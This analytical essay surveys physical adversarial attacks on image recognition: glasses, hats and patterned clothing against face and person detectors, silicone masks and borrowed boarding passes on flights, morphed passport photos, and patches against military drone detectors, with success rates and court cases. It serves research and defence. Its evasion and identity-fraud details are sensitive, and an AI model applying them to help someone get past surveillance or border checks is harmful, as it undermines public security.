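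Each researcher first tried to avoid recognition by each network. Five of these six attempts worked in at least 97 percent of the photographs. The sixth failed in every photograph until the researcher put on larger frames, which worked in 80 percent. He was the only person in that network's training data who wore glasses, so the network probably associated glasses with him.

Impersonation was much less dependable. Each researcher tried to pass as a randomly chosen person on each network. When the networks accepted only confident matches, two of the six attempts worked in every photograph, two worked in none, and the other two worked in 48 and 75 percent. The average was 54 percent, but the actual rate was far from that in four of the six attempts. A wearer with a copy of the network could test a particular impersonation beforehand. Without a copy, 54 percent might be the best available guess.

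The two weakest impersonations worked about one time in six before the researchers required confident matches. The researchers thought that rate might be enough to get through a door that allows unlimited attempts, but not one that limits them.

In *AdvHat* (2019), Komkov and Petiushko put a printed sticker on a hat and tested it against ArcFace, which they considered the best public face-recognition model. ArcFace scores the similarity of two photographs, with a maximum of 1. Ten people aged 5 to 36 faced the camera in even light. The sticker lowered the score by more than 0.5 for most of them, and only one person still scored above 0.2. The sticker had the least effect on two children under ten.

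Komkov and Petiushko gave no success rate because it depends on the score an operator requires for a match. They noted that this threshold could be anywhere from 0.328 to 0.823, depending on how many false matches the operator will tolerate. Someone who scores 0.4 in the hat would be recognised at the lowest threshold but not at the highest, and usually wouldn't know which threshold was in use. An operator looking for a dangerous person has good reason to set a low threshold and check the false alarms by hand.

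Four of the ten people also wore their hats in eight other head positions and three other kinds of light, and the scores generally rose. The scores stayed below 0.2 when the wearer leaned forward and increased as the head came up. Komkov and Petiushko believed that the hat still worked as long as the camera could see the sticker, but warned that the test was too small to confirm this. The hat had less effect on other face-recognition models.

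### Shirts against person detectors

A shirt is harder to use than a hat because it folds as the wearer moves. In 2020 researchers tested a patterned T-shirt against two person detectors, YOLOv2 and Faster R-CNN, by filming two or three people walking, one of them in the shirt. YOLOv2 missed the wearer in 57 percent of video frames, and Faster R-CNN missed the wearer in 47 percent. When the researchers added the pattern to videos digitally instead, the rates were 74 and 61 percent.

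The shirt worked against YOLOv2 in 64 percent of frames indoors and 47 percent outdoors, where the light varied more. In a separate posture test, it worked in 63 percent of frames when the wearer ran on the spot but only 32 percent when the wearer sat down, which hid part of the pattern. It worked well up to about 20 degrees from head-on and 4 metres away. Success fell sharply at 30 degrees, and beyond 7 metres the camera could not capture the pattern clearly.

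The choice of detector mattered even more than posture. In digital tests, a pattern designed for one of the two detectors fooled the other only 10 to 13 percent of the time.

Another group that year made patterned sweatshirts as an "invisibility cloak". One person wore them at ten locations, facing towards and away from the camera at two distances. The best designs fooled YOLOv2 in about half of the photographs but did not transfer well to other detectors. The group had first tried the patterns on posters, and FCOS was the easiest detector to fool. But FCOS was quite robust to the sweatshirts, so an attacker who had practised with posters would have been overconfident.

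### Passing several cameras

The 2020 T-shirt tests included three busy scenes. Against YOLOv2, the shirt worked in 73 percent of frames in an office, 65 percent in a car park and 54 percent at a crossroads, an average of 64 percent. Suppose someone leaves the office, walks through the car park and crosses the road, with a camera at each place. If each percentage is the chance of passing that camera, and the three chances are independent, the chance of passing them all is

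$$0.73\times0.65\times0.54\approx0.26$$

The results are independent only if passing the office camera makes the wearer neither more nor less likely to pass the next one. That is doubtful, because the same person is wearing the same shirt, and all three cameras may run the same software. If the shirt fits badly, it may fail everywhere. At best, every trip that succeeds at the crossroads also succeeds at the other two places, and the overall chance is 54 percent. At worst it is zero, because the three failure rates add up to 108 percent, which is enough for at least one camera to catch the wearer on every trip. Only a test in which the same people walk the whole route could narrow that range.

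Even the separate percentages are shares of video frames, so they don't really give the chance of passing a camera undetected. The same is true of the rates in *VFACamou* (2026), a recent outdoor test of patterned clothing. A rate of 73 percent could mean that the shirt hides its wearer throughout 73 percent of videos, or that it fails in 27 percent of the frames of every video. In the second case, a system that raises an alarm after a single detection would catch the wearer every time. A system that waits for several detections in a row would be easier to get past.

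### Clothing tests in 2025 and 2026

Newer patterns work from more directions and against newer detectors. *AdvTiles* (2026) reports a camouflage outfit that evaded detection more than 90 percent of the time from most angles around the wearer. The success of AdvCaT, an earlier design, varied widely with the angle.

*Physical Adversarial Examples for Person Detectors in Thermal Images* (2026) covers clothing meant to hide people from heat-sensing cameras. The detector YOLOv9 missed people wearing it 80 percent of the time indoors and 77 percent outdoors. It missed people in randomly patterned clothes about a quarter of the time, and people in ordinary clothes 7 to 8 percent of the time. The clothing's success rate fell quickly beyond 8 metres, much as the T-shirt's had beyond 7 metres in 2020.

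*Physical Adversarial Clothing Evades Visible-Thermal Detectors via Non-Overlapping RGB-T Pattern* (2026) describes a larger test of a shirt and trousers designed to work against ordinary and thermal cameras at once. Five volunteers took part indoors and outdoors, from morning until nightfall, at distances of 2 to 15 metres and from every side. The clothes hid their wearers in an average of 71 percent of images across five detectors. The lowest rate was 61 percent, against a version of YOLOv11 that used the ordinary camera. That detector missed people in ordinary clothes 9 percent of the time.

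In simulation, the same design had succeeded 99.6 percent of the time on average. The success rate therefore fell more between simulation and real clothes than it had for the 2020 T-shirt, although the new test covered more angles and longer distances. An attacker who could practise only on a computer would have expected the design to work almost every time.

The 116 videos averaged 45 seconds and were sampled once a second. At a 61 percent success rate, someone wearing the pattern in view for that long would still be visible to the detector in about 17 of the 45 samples. The missed samples would spoil an automatic count of how long the person stayed, but they would not keep the person off a list of people who had been there.

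Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods*, studied what happens when the wearer doesn't know how the defender has protected the detector. They made several sets of clothes and tested them against an unprotected Faster R-CNN detector and against the same detector with each of nine defences. Two actors turned in circles in front of the camera. The averages below give the ten versions of the detector equal weight.

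| Version the clothes were designed against | Average success | Success against the worst version |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 69% | 5% |
| Adversarially trained | 68% | 47% |
| Undefended, adversarially trained and one other | 87% | 65% |

The first two sets resemble the argument's choice between disguises. The second set's average success rate is only one percentage point lower than the first's, but the first set nearly always fails against an adversarially trained detector. A spy who dislikes unknown odds would therefore choose the second set.

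In the transfer attacks that Fenaux and colleagues tested, an attacker had to accept lower average success to get a better lower bound. Zhang and colleagues improved both the average and the lower bound by designing one pattern against several versions of the detector. If other attackers can do the same, unreliability becomes a weaker reason for them to avoid patterned clothes.

The lower bound of 65 percent is still far from dependable. It is an average over all angles at a distance of 4 metres. Seen from the front, the clothes succeeded more than 80 percent of the time against every defence, but most defences did better from the side, where less of the pattern is visible. When Zhang and colleagues also varied the distance, they reported only that success stayed above 20 percent. Both actors were in their twenties and at least 178 cm tall. The pattern may sit differently on other bodies,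 and in simulations a slight shift made it less effective.

All ten versions were also built on one detector design from 2015. *Physical Adversarial Clothing Evades Visible-Thermal Detectors via Non-Overlapping RGB-T Pattern* reports simulated tests across different detectors. Patterns designed against any one of three other detectors fooled YOLOv11 at most 1 percent of the time. A pattern designed against several detectors, including YOLOv11, fooled it 96 percent of the time. The same pattern also fooled four detectors not used in its design, at rates from 76 to 99 percent.

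How well a printed patch works can depend on the position of the camera. The patches in *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026) worked best head-on and at only 1 to 1.5 metres. The test included 20 trials for each combination of distance and angle. Even if all 20 succeed, an attacker can be 95 percent confident only that the true success rate is above about 86 percent.

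The other test, in *Physically Realistic Sequence-Level Adversarial Clothing for Robust Human-Detection Evasion* (2025), measured success over whole sequences of images instead of single frames. AdvCaT, which had worked near eye level, failed almost entirely when the camera looked down at angles of 40 to 70 degrees. Many security cameras look down from ceilings or poles. The new design had high success rates at all these angles. The comparison used preset types of fabric, so it was probably simulated, and the real clothes may do worse.

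Success rates from different tests are hard to compare because researchers used different confidence thresholds. The T-shirt test of 2020 counted a detection only if the model's confidence was at least 0.7. The five-volunteer test used 0.6, and Zhang and colleagues used 0.5. A higher threshold makes a person easier to hide. As with the hat, a wearer usually won't know the operator's threshold, and the operator can lower it without changing the model.

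### The cost of looking suspicious

A pattern that fools a camera can still draw a guard's attention. Raff and colleagues point out that other people can see from the sticker on the hat that the wearer is trying to hide, so it may draw more scrutiny than a bare face would. They say the same of other showy clothes, including the sweatshirts of 2020. Someone could also crop the sticker out of the picture and run the face-recognition search again.

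A pattern that people can notice lowers the wearer's chance of success and makes failure worse. Suppose a pattern fools the camera 80 percent of the time, and a guard independently notices it 30 percent of the time. The wearer gets past both only 56 percent of the time. Someone flagged by a camera in ordinary clothes can claim it made a mistake, but that is harder in a shirt designed to defeat cameras. If the shirt raises the penalty for failure from equal to the value of success to three times that value, the break-even success rate rises from 50 to 75 percent, and a 56 percent chance is no longer worth taking.

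Gilmer and colleagues argued that someone trying to get past a checkpoint would prefer a good prosthetic disguise, which also fools the guard, to glasses that fool only the computer. The guard may compare the traveller with the photograph that the system returns. If the system has matched a young woman to a 79-year-old man, which was the aim of one of the 2016 glasses tests, the guard can see the mismatch at a glance.

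The researchers who made the glasses chose them partly to avoid this problem, since people wear glasses anyway and the wearer would have an innocent explanation. But they didn't test whether observers found the frames odd. The survey *Physical Adversarial Attacks For Camera-based Smart Systems* (2023) reports that they later argued the frames were still conspicuous.

Camouflage clothes may be a better way to avoid attention, since many people wear camouflage for fashion. The outfit in *AdvTiles* suggests that a camouflage pattern can also work from most angles. Zhang and colleagues made clothes that held up against nine defences but didn't try to make them look natural, so their results don't show whether an inconspicuous outfit could be equally robust.

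How suspicious a pattern looks depends on how many people wear it for fun. Suppose one visitor in 1,000 has something serious to hide, and half of those visitors wear a patterned shirt. If one in 10,000 of the other visitors wears the same shirt for fun, about 83 percent of the people a guard sees in it have something to hide. If one in 100 does, the share falls to about 5 percent, and stopping everyone in the shirt would mostly waste the guard's time.

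Software may be worse than people at noticing these patterns. Two of the defences that Zhang and colleagues tested, SAC and NAPGuard, look for a suspicious patch in the image. Neither reduced the success of any of the four sets of clothes. A defender with those tools would still have needed a guard to notice the clothes.

### People with little to lose

Someone who wants cameras in shops and streets to record less of their movements can accept much lower odds. If the pattern fails, the system records what it would have recorded anyway, and the wearer has lost the price of a shirt and perhaps drawn some stares. The break-even success rate is therefore close to zero. This person also passes many cameras over many days, so the average success rate is a reasonable guide to the benefit, as it is for a spammer. A shirt that works in 57 percent of frames could be worth wearing even if it fails whenever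 the wearer sits down.

The benefit may be smaller than the percentage suggests. A shop's software could link the frames in which it does detect the customer and reconstruct most of the route. A shirt that hides a body from a person detector may also do nothing against a separate face detector. Failure has minor consequences only in some places. A security guard may follow a customer in strange clothes around a shop, and an obvious attempt to hide could be dangerous at a demonstration where the police are arresting people.

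The blogger futabato (2022), in *Adversarial T-shirt! Evading Person Detectors in A Physical World*, noted that the T-shirt tested in 2020 was on sale at the online shop Redbubble and looked surprisingly wearable outdoors. This isn't evidence that anyone wore it to avoid a camera. Raff and colleagues examined supposedly real-world attacks on machine learning and classed the hat as purely academic.

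Selling a pattern also makes it easier to defeat. Gilmer and colleagues observe that a defender who has seen an attacker's method can collect examples and train a new model on them. Anyone who runs a camera system could buy the same shirt, photograph it and retrain the detector. A shopper would lose little if the shirt stopped working without warning, but someone who needed it at a checkpoint would first have to find out whether the operator had already retrained the detector.

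## Masks, borrowed documents and blended passport photos

Gilmer and colleagues expected someone at a checkpoint to prefer a good prosthetic disguise to patterned glasses. They also imagined a group of people on a watch list who want to get any one member into a guarded area. The area has cameras that can recognise everyone in the group, and guards who can't but who check that every visitor's face is visible. The group can choose whichever member and disguise work best, as long as the result looks like a real person with a mostly uncovered face.

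A modern silicone mask comes close to meeting that condition. It covers the head and neck, so no edge shows above the collar, and it leaves the wearer's own eyes and mouth visible. At least one person has, with help, boarded an international flight in such a mask.

### The old man on the flight to Vancouver

On 29 October 2010, a passenger who looked like an elderly white man boarded an Air Canada flight from Hong Kong to Vancouver. He wore a leather cap, glasses and a brown cardigan. During the flight he went into the washroom and came out looking like an Asian man in his early twenties. Citing a leaked Canadian border alert, CTV News reported that he had apparently boarded with only a boarding pass and a frequent-flyer card, both belonging to a 55-year-old American. According to CP24, the crew later handed over a bag containing what the alert called a "disguise kit".

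Accounts differ on how much the mask achieved. *Hyper-realistic Face Masks in a Live Passport-Checking Task* (Robertson, Sanders and colleagues, 2020) says that the man had stolen the American's passport and that the mask got him through passport control. But a Hong Kong immigration officer quoted in the South China Morning Post's *Man-in-the-mask people-smuggling gang busted* said that the gang's clients arrived at the airport with genuine travel documents, and that gang members in the restricted zone then gave them false documents and other people's boarding passes. A former Canadian intelligence officer guessed that the passenger had passed the first check as himself and put the mask on afterwards. If so, officers at passport control compared his real face with his real photograph, and the mask had to work only at the boarding gate and on the plane.

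The gang had help at the gate too. Hong Kong District Court's *HKSAR v. Chau Pak-kin* (2011) explains why a ground service agent was jailed for three years. The judge found that he had agreed to turn a "wilful blind eye" when he was on duty at the gate. He was there for two of the four incidents in which unauthorised passengers boarded. Hong Kong government's *Former airport ground staff member jailed for conspiracy* (2011) links him to the masked passenger's flight. The judge could not establish what he had done at the gate. The published judgment refers to a later appeal. The court acquitted a second gate worker for lack of evidence, according to South China Morning Post's *Judge slams stowaway accused*.

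The mask did not fool everyone. A flight attendant told the court that ground staff and a passenger had pointed out the old man's youthful hands before take-off. The attendant took a closer look and told his supervisors, who informed the pilot, but the pilot had the doors closed anyway. Nearly four hours later, a woman stopped a young man from sitting in a seat she thought was the old man's.

Whether the disguise failed depends on what the passenger wanted. He claimed refugee protection when he landed, so Canada could not prosecute him for entering illegally. It held him for about three months and then released him on a $5,000 bond. If he had always meant to claim asylum, the mask only had to last until the plane left Hong Kong. Taking it off over the Pacific led to his detention, but being caught at the gate would have stopped him from reaching Canada.

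The people who had helped him lost more. The alert reached the press within a week, and Hong Kong police and immigration officers raided ten addresses the following January. The gang had charged each client about 300,000 yuan, and the immigration officer estimated that it had smuggled about ten people. Without the scene over the seat, investigators might never have heard of the others, and no one knows how many other passengers have worn masks without being caught.

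A disguise is harder to pass off when an official compares it with a passport. In June 2024, a 24-year-old man at Delhi airport posed as a 67-year-old with a ticket to Canada. blogTO's *Someone disguised as an old man was seized at Indian airport* (2024) reports that security officers noticed something odd about his appearance and stopped him before he boarded.

### Borrowed names and bribed staff

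Most of the people in the Hong Kong cases used a simpler method. Someone entitled to travel checked in for a flight and gave the boarding pass to the stowaway inside the airport, and the stowaway boarded in that person's name. The reports of the trial mention seven stowaways but only one disguise. The masked man was travelling as someone of a different race and more than 30 years older, which is probably why he needed a mask.

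The method has often failed. In May 2009, immigration officers stopped three people at the gate for a flight to Vancouver, according to *HKSAR v L.F.-C*, a case summary from the United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime. One of them had a forged Hong Kong passport and a boarding pass in the defendant's name.

Smugglers reduced the risk by paying airline staff for information. The ICAC, Hong Kong's anti-corruption agency, describes three members of Cathay Pacific's ground crew who looked up travellers in the airline's computer system before check-in and warned the smugglers of any security checks on them. The smugglers could then call off a journey while they would still lose little by doing so, as CIA officers in Moscow did when they thought someone was following them. The smugglers could not have learned as much about a particular flight on a particular day by testing a mask in private.

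The information was also cheap. One of the three, an airline worker, took between 1,000 and 2,000 Hong Kong dollars per traveller, 18,000 in all, and went to prison for 20 months. The other gang charged its clients about 351,000 Hong Kong dollars, and a bribe of 2,000 would be less than 1 percent of that fee. The smugglers got a more dependable method, and the airline worker took on much of the risk.

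People continued to use the method after these cases. The Hong Kong government announced that a court jailed a man for 32 months in June 2024 for obtaining a boarding pass in 2019 so that someone else could travel to Toronto. *臺灣高雄地方法院刑事判決 114年度訴字第785號*, a February 2026 judgment from Taiwan's Kaohsiung District Court, concerns a 2023 scheme to get a stowaway to Brisbane. The court sentenced the recruiter to nine months and the woman who lent her name to four months, which she could convert into a fine.

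So far this roughly fits the argument about cautious attackers, except that the dependable part of the method was a person rather than a better disguise. None of these accounts mentions face recognition at the gate. There may have been no such system to fool, in which case the smugglers didn't reject a machine-learning attack.

### How often people notice a silicone mask

Sanders, Ueda and colleagues (2017), in *Hyper-realistic face masks*, tested whether people notice these masks without being warned about them. They asked 60 students in York and 60 in Kyoto to judge the age, attractiveness and trustworthiness of twenty photographed faces, one of which was a mask. Nobody mentioned a mask afterwards, even when asked whether any face had seemed unusual. The researchers then sat a man in a mask on a campus bench and asked passers-by about him from either 5 or 20 metres away. Of 160 people,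 two mentioned a mask unprompted and three more did after a hint, all five of them from 5 metres away.

Some viewers may have suspected a mask without saying so. When the researchers asked the passers-by to guess whether the man was wearing one, 42.5 percent said yes, while 8.6 percent said the same of a man showing his own face.

Passport officers stand much closer to travellers than 5 metres, so Robertson and colleagues repeated the test at 2 metres. At London's Science Museum, 54 visitors played the part of border officers and compared a seated traveller, who wore a mask of a young man, with a passport photograph. When asked for any other reason to refuse him entry, 13 percent mentioned the mask. Of the rest, 11 percent picked disguise from a list, though a table in the same paper gives 36 percent for that question, so the prompted figure is uncertain. After reading about mask fraud, 90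 percent said he was wearing a mask. Because every visitor saw a masked man, the test doesn't show how many would have accused an unmasked traveller after the same warning.

The matching results are less favorable to an impostor. Half the visitors saw a passport with a photograph of the mask itself, and 82 percent of them accepted it. The others saw one with a photograph of a real man of similar appearance, and only 8 percent accepted it. People rarely notice the mask, but they usually notice that it doesn't match the man in the passport. With an 8 percent chance of acceptance, an attempt is worthwhile only if the loss from capture would be less than a tenth of the gain from success. With an 82 percent chance, the loss could be as much as four and a half times the gain.

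Both figures are rough. About 27 people saw each passport, so 8 percent is only about two people. The mask was also not a copy of the man in the photograph. The 82 percent may be about what a genuine traveller would get from these visitors, because they averaged the same score on a standard test of matching real faces.

A traveller meets several people on the way to a plane. If each of five people has an independent 13 percent chance of noticing the mask at close range, the wearer gets past all five only about half the time. The visitors in London also had no need to talk to the mask wearer. Sanders and colleagues observed that masks mute smiles and frowns and probably interfere with speech, which an officer might notice after a few questions. On the other hand, an officer with a queue has limited time to look at each face. In *More human than human* (Sanders, Ueda and colleagues, 2019),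 people distinguishing photographs of masks from those of real faces were wrong 33 percent of the time when they had half a second, and 20 percent of the time with no time limit.

Publicity makes the masks less useful. In York, students who already knew that such masks existed picked the mask out of the twenty photographs 79 percent of the time, compared with 55 percent for the other students. But the students also mistook an average of two and a half real faces each for masks. Guards who were that quick to suspect a mask would spend much of the day checking elderly passengers who weren't wearing one.

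Masks have worked well for people who want to pass as someone else and don't have to match a document. One white bank robber in the United States wore a mask of a black man, and six of seven tellers then picked an innocent black man out of a set of photographs. Police held him until the robber's girlfriend came forward.

### One photograph for two people

A traveller doesn't need a mask if the passport photograph already looks like them. Face morphing blends photographs of two people into one that resembles both. If a passport office accepts the blend from one of them, it issues a genuine passport that either can use, because the photograph matches both people whether a guard or face-recognition software checks it. A morph shown to face-recognition software is an adversarial example under the broad definition that Gilmer and colleagues use.

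NIST announced in August 2025 that people were using morphs for identity fraud. Ngan and Grother (2025), in *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) MORPH 4B*, report that the cases found so far were discovered through traditional border and immigration work, and that the total is hard to estimate without software that detects morphs. The known cases are therefore the ones in which something went wrong for the fraudster, perhaps for reasons unrelated to the photograph.

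Face recognition has not got much better at resisting morphs. NIST's *FATE MORPH*, an ongoing test of commercial and academic software, measures how often both people match the blended photograph, at a setting where only one in 10,000 pairs of different people would match by mistake. In May 2026, Biometric Update's *NIST sees biometrics developers closing in on operational morph detection* reported from Ngan's latest summary that, over seven years, five leading developers had greatly reduced how often their software fails to recognise genuine travellers, but had made it little or no better at resisting morphs.

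Software built to find morphs has improved far more. In *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 4*, Ngan, Grother and colleagues (2020) found that detectors working from a single photograph generally caught fewer than 12 percent of morphs when set to wrongly flag one genuine photograph in 100. The exception was a University of Bologna detector, which caught 95 percent of the morphs made by the university's own method. By 2025, the best single-photograph detectors caught up to 100 percent of morphs at the same setting if they had trained on examples from the program that made them. They could catch well below 40 percent of morphs from an unfamiliar program.

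A detector does better with a second photograph that officials know is genuine, such as one taken at a border gate. The best detectors that use one caught between 72 and 90 percent of morphs in NIST's 2025 figures, whichever program had made the morphs.

Even a detector that catches most morphed passport photos is awkward to use. Suppose one traveller in 10,000 carries a passport with a morphed photo, and a gate's detector catches 72 percent of these travellers and wrongly flags one genuine traveller in 100. Among a million travellers, it would catch 72 of the 100 morphs and raise about 10,000 false alarms, so officers would have to investigate about 140 people to find each morph. Ngan and Grother therefore suggest that an agency might set the detector to raise no more alarms than its staff can handle, though it would then miss more morphs. Ngan has also suggested running detectors in the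 background and investigating flagged cases later.

### Why criminals adopted morphs

Morphing looks like a counterexample to the claim that people with a lot to lose avoid machine-learning attacks. One explanation is that attackers can check the photograph in advance. Two people can hold a printed blend of their faces beside their own and judge whether a stranger would believe it. They cannot check patterned glasses this way against an unseen camera, because a person cannot tell by looking at the pattern whether the software will misread it.

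The test is informative because a morph looks like both people. Ngan and Grother say that morphing works best when each person could plausibly pass the picture off as a photo of themselves alone, which is easier if the two are of the same sex and similar age and race. An attack that relies on one model's particular errors may fail against the next model, but a good likeness tends to fool most software and most guards. Ngan hopes that morphing "may naturally go away" if developers build software that can tell twins apart.

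An applicant who checks a blended photo at home can't find out whether the passport office uses a morph detector, or whether that detector was trained on the kind of blend the applicant used. That training can make the difference between almost certain detection and a better than even chance of getting through. Someone launching a transfer attack on an unseen model faces the same uncertainty.

The other explanation is that a refused application does less harm than an arrest at a border. Let *a* be the chance that the passport office accepts the photograph and *b* the chance that the traveller then gets across. If a refusal costs *L*ₐ and an arrest at the border costs *L*ᵦ, the average payoff is

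$$a\,\bigl[bG-(1-b)L_b\bigr]-(1-a)L_a$$

Suppose the passport office accepts the blended photograph 60 percent of the time and the border accepts the traveller 95 percent of the time, for an overall success rate of 57 percent. Suppose also that the loss from a refusal at the office is half the gain, *G*, and the loss from an arrest at the border is nine times *G*. The plan is just worth trying, with an average payoff of a tenth of *G*. A traveller wearing a mask with the same 57 percent chance of success would lose 3.3 times *G* on average, because every failure would happen at the border and lead to arrest.

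A refusal may still put the applicant at risk, though, because the authorities now have a real name and a doctored photograph. In Hong Kong, making a false statement to an immigration officer carries a maximum sentence of 14 years in prison. The applicant can try to pass a morph off as a bad picture, and the outcome depends largely on whether the office asks for another one or calls the police. The applicant may also be an accomplice with a clean record, since the wanted person does not need to appear until the passport has arrived.

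The two explanations seem to cover different stages. The check at home gives an attacker confidence about the border, where failure has serious consequences. A refusal at the passport office is less serious, so the attacker can tolerate knowing so little about how that office will respond. Masks suggest that a rehearsal alone is not enough. Anyone can try a mask on friends, but its first real test is still in front of officials who can make an arrest, and Robertson and colleagues could point to only "at least one" border crossing in a mask. This is weak evidence, because a mask also matches most passports poorly and is very hard to explain away.

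NIST's preferred defence is to stop people from submitting their own photographs, which would remove both advantages. If an official takes the picture, the applicant can't inspect a blend beforehand and must attempt any deception in person. This should reduce morphing under either explanation, so it couldn't show which matters more. Researchers would learn more by comparing countries that prosecute applicants for morphs with countries that only ask for a new photograph.

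A morphed passport also becomes riskier over time. Its holder cannot change the photograph when a border installs a better detector, and someone who crossed safely last year could be identified from stored images this year. At a gate that detects 72 percent of morphs and acts on every alarm, the holder would have a 28 percent chance of crossing, which is too low for almost anyone who would go to prison if caught.

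### Face checks over the internet

Fraudsters in China got through face verification without going to a checkpoint. They used stolen photographs and deepfakes (realistic fake images or videos of a person) in a tax-invoice fraud worth about 77 million dollars, a sum large enough to attract people with plenty to lose.

A fraudster who fails an online check, however, is out of a guard's reach. The face and name in the records belong to somebody else, and if the system allows another attempt, the fraudster may lose only a few minutes. Prison is still possible, but it depends mainly on whether investigators later trace the money or the people behind the accounts. A stricter face check would lower the success rate but would not necessarily make each failure more dangerous. Locking the account and alerting the real owner after one suspicious attempt would lower the success rate and also make failure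 more dangerous.

Distance also helps people who wear masks. Robertson and colleagues mention criminals who used a silicone mask to impersonate a French minister in video calls with business leaders, and took 80 million euros before anyone stopped them. That is about as much as the criminals who fooled software made.

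## Hiding vehicles and aircraft from image recognition

An army that hides a missile launcher from drones has more to lose than a fraudster facing an online check. If the camouflage fails, the crew may not live to try again. The argument about cautious attackers implies that armies should trust nets, sheds and forests over patterns designed to fool software. (When software does the searching, the side that hides is the attacker in an evasion attack, even if the other side has the missiles.)

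Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues (2022), in *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, examined such patterns for RAND, an American research organisation. They imagined US forces searching for a valuable enemy target with cameras, radar and intercepted radio signals. Software searches the data and people review only what it finds, so the enemy wants the software to miss the target. The team concluded that these attacks were less of a threat than academic papers implied, and that there were often cheaper and more practical ways to hide. The team used attack methods and models that were several years old, so its figures describe an earlier generation of image recognition.

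### How much the attacker needs to know

The team began with CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of ten kinds of object. A simple model classified 73 percent of them correctly. The team then attacked the model, varying how much the attacker knew about it. When the attacker did not have the model, the team trained a surrogate model.

| What the attacker knew | Model's accuracy under attack |
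|---|---|
| Everything | 8% |
| Training data and architecture | 10% |
| Training data only | 16% |
| Architecture only | 15% |
| Neither | 18% |

Random guessing would score about 10 percent, so every attack came close to making the model useless. The attack was only ten percentage points less effective when the attacker knew neither the data nor the architecture. This weakens the claim that attackers can't count on fooling an unfamiliar model, although experiments on transfer attacks with unknown training data gave much less consistent results. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the pictures in CIFAR-10 are so alike that the attacker's surrogate was very similar to the target. They also blurred the surrogate's training pictures to imitate a different camera, and the target's accuracy under attack rose only from 18 to 20 percent.

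As one defence, the team split the training data among three models so that the defender could replace one if the enemy stole it. This backfired because each model was so weak that even the attacker with the least knowledge cut its accuracy to between 10 and 12 percent.

The attacker in these tests could change every pixel of an image file. To do that in a war, the enemy would have to break into the US network, where it could do far more damage than it would by hiding one vehicle. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025) likewise describes cyberattacks on AI systems as often more practical than adversarial examples for attackers with access. The RAND team therefore turned to changes an enemy could make to the target itself.

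### A Jeep in the desert

For the field test, the team attached printed patches to a Jeep and laid others along its route. A drone photographer filmed the Jeep from up to 400 feet, and the team ran three detectors on the video. The team had full knowledge of all three detectors when it designed the patches.

The printed patches were much less effective than the digitally added ones, which had cut detection to nearly zero. At about 100 feet, the printed patches could make a detector report the Jeep as two objects. From higher up, the camera could not capture the pattern clearly and the patches stopped working. The RAND team gives no success rate for lower heights. Two boxes around one Jeep might also not fool a person who reviewed the image.

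Printing may not explain the whole difference. The digital test used pictures from the detectors' training collections, while the field test took place in desert and dense foliage. Two of the three detectors were trained on satellite pictures of built-up areas, and one of these often labelled the Jeep a building.

A military aircraft might watch from 25,000 feet up and 250 kilometres away. The team estimated that a patch would then have to be at least as big as a football field, which is too big for anything that moves. A more powerful lens could make out a smaller pattern, but the enemy can't choose the lens. US forces could also analyse each image at several sizes, and a patch that works at one size would probably fail at another.

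The 100-foot limit matters less if the camera is on a drone that has to hit the vehicle, since the drone must come within 100 feet, but it has normally selected its target by then.

### One frame in a hundred

Zhang and colleagues also considered a moving vehicle with a patch that works in 99 percent of video frames. At 30 frames per second, the software detects the vehicle about once every 3.3 seconds on average. A truck travelling at 60 kilometres per hour covers about 55 metres in that time, so the detections would reveal its route.

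If a patch hides a vehicle in 99 percent of video frames, and each frame is independent, the vehicle's chance of staying hidden for ten seconds at 30 frames per second is 0.99^300, or about 5 percent. For a 90 percent chance of staying hidden for a minute, the patch would have to work in about 99.994 percent of frames.

In a note, the RAND team says that it assumed uncorrelated errors. Real errors probably are correlated, because neighbouring frames show almost the same picture. If glare spoils the pattern in one frame, it will probably spoil the next one too. Failures then come in runs. If a run lasts *m* frames on average, the time between the start of one run and the start of the next averages

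$$T=\frac{m}{f(1-s)}$$

seconds, where *f* is the number of frames per second and *s* is the share of frames in which the patch works. With single-frame failures, *T* is 3.3 seconds. If each failure lasts five seconds, *m* is 150 and *T* is 500 seconds, or more than eight minutes. A drone that watches for one minute would then miss the vehicle about 88 percent of the time, provided the runs start at random. If conditions never change during a flight, 99 flights in 100 see nothing and the other sees the vehicle throughout.

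Correlation between failures does not always help the side that is hiding. Suppose the software ignores anything it detects in fewer than three frames in a row. If a vehicle's patch fails independently in each frame, the software would take about nine hours, on average, to report the vehicle. A failure lasting five seconds would be reported almost immediately.

The patches' effectiveness in the Jeep test depended heavily on height, which suggests that results can be strongly correlated from frame to frame. A drone that stayed at 200 feet would have detected the Jeep in frame after frame. As with the patterned T-shirts, the share of frames in which the disguise worked doesn't by itself show how often it would last a whole flight.

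Repeated looks help the searching side only if its software keeps track of them. Zhang and colleagues describe an Uber test car that killed a pedestrian pushing a bicycle across a road in Arizona in 2018. In the last 5.6 seconds before the crash, the car's software reclassified her at least six times, each time discarding the record of her earlier movements. Two of the car's three types of sensor also failed to detect her correctly. The RAND team expected a printed patch to be useless against radar, but cited the crash as a warning that a difficult target can defeat several sensors at once.

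### Reflectors and static

Synthetic aperture radar makes pictures from radio echoes and works at night and through vegetation. The RAND team tested it by simulating foot-wide metal reflectors, which send the radar's pulses straight back and show up as bright spots. The reflectors are cheap and easy to carry.

The team measured the detector by its mean average precision, a score from 0 to 100 percent for both locating vehicles and naming their type. The score fell from 57 to 32 percent when the team put a reflector on each vehicle, but stayed at 57 when the team scattered reflectors at random. It recovered to 56 after the team retrained the detector on vehicles with reflectors. The score also falls when the detector finds a vehicle but misnames it, so the drop to 32 doesn't measure how many vehicles the detector missed.

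Reflectors can also attract attention, because bright spots on a radar picture usually come from man-made objects. An analyst might send an aircraft with a camera to check. The team thought that transmitters which add false echoes could fool people as well as software, and it saw no reason for an enemy to limit itself to tricks that fool only software.

Retraining protects the detector only after someone notices the attack. The team estimated that a software update could take hours, but that noticing the attack would depend partly on luck and spot checks, because nobody has a reason to look when a vehicle is well hidden. An attack that stops working once it is discovered may still be enough for an army that needs it for one battle.

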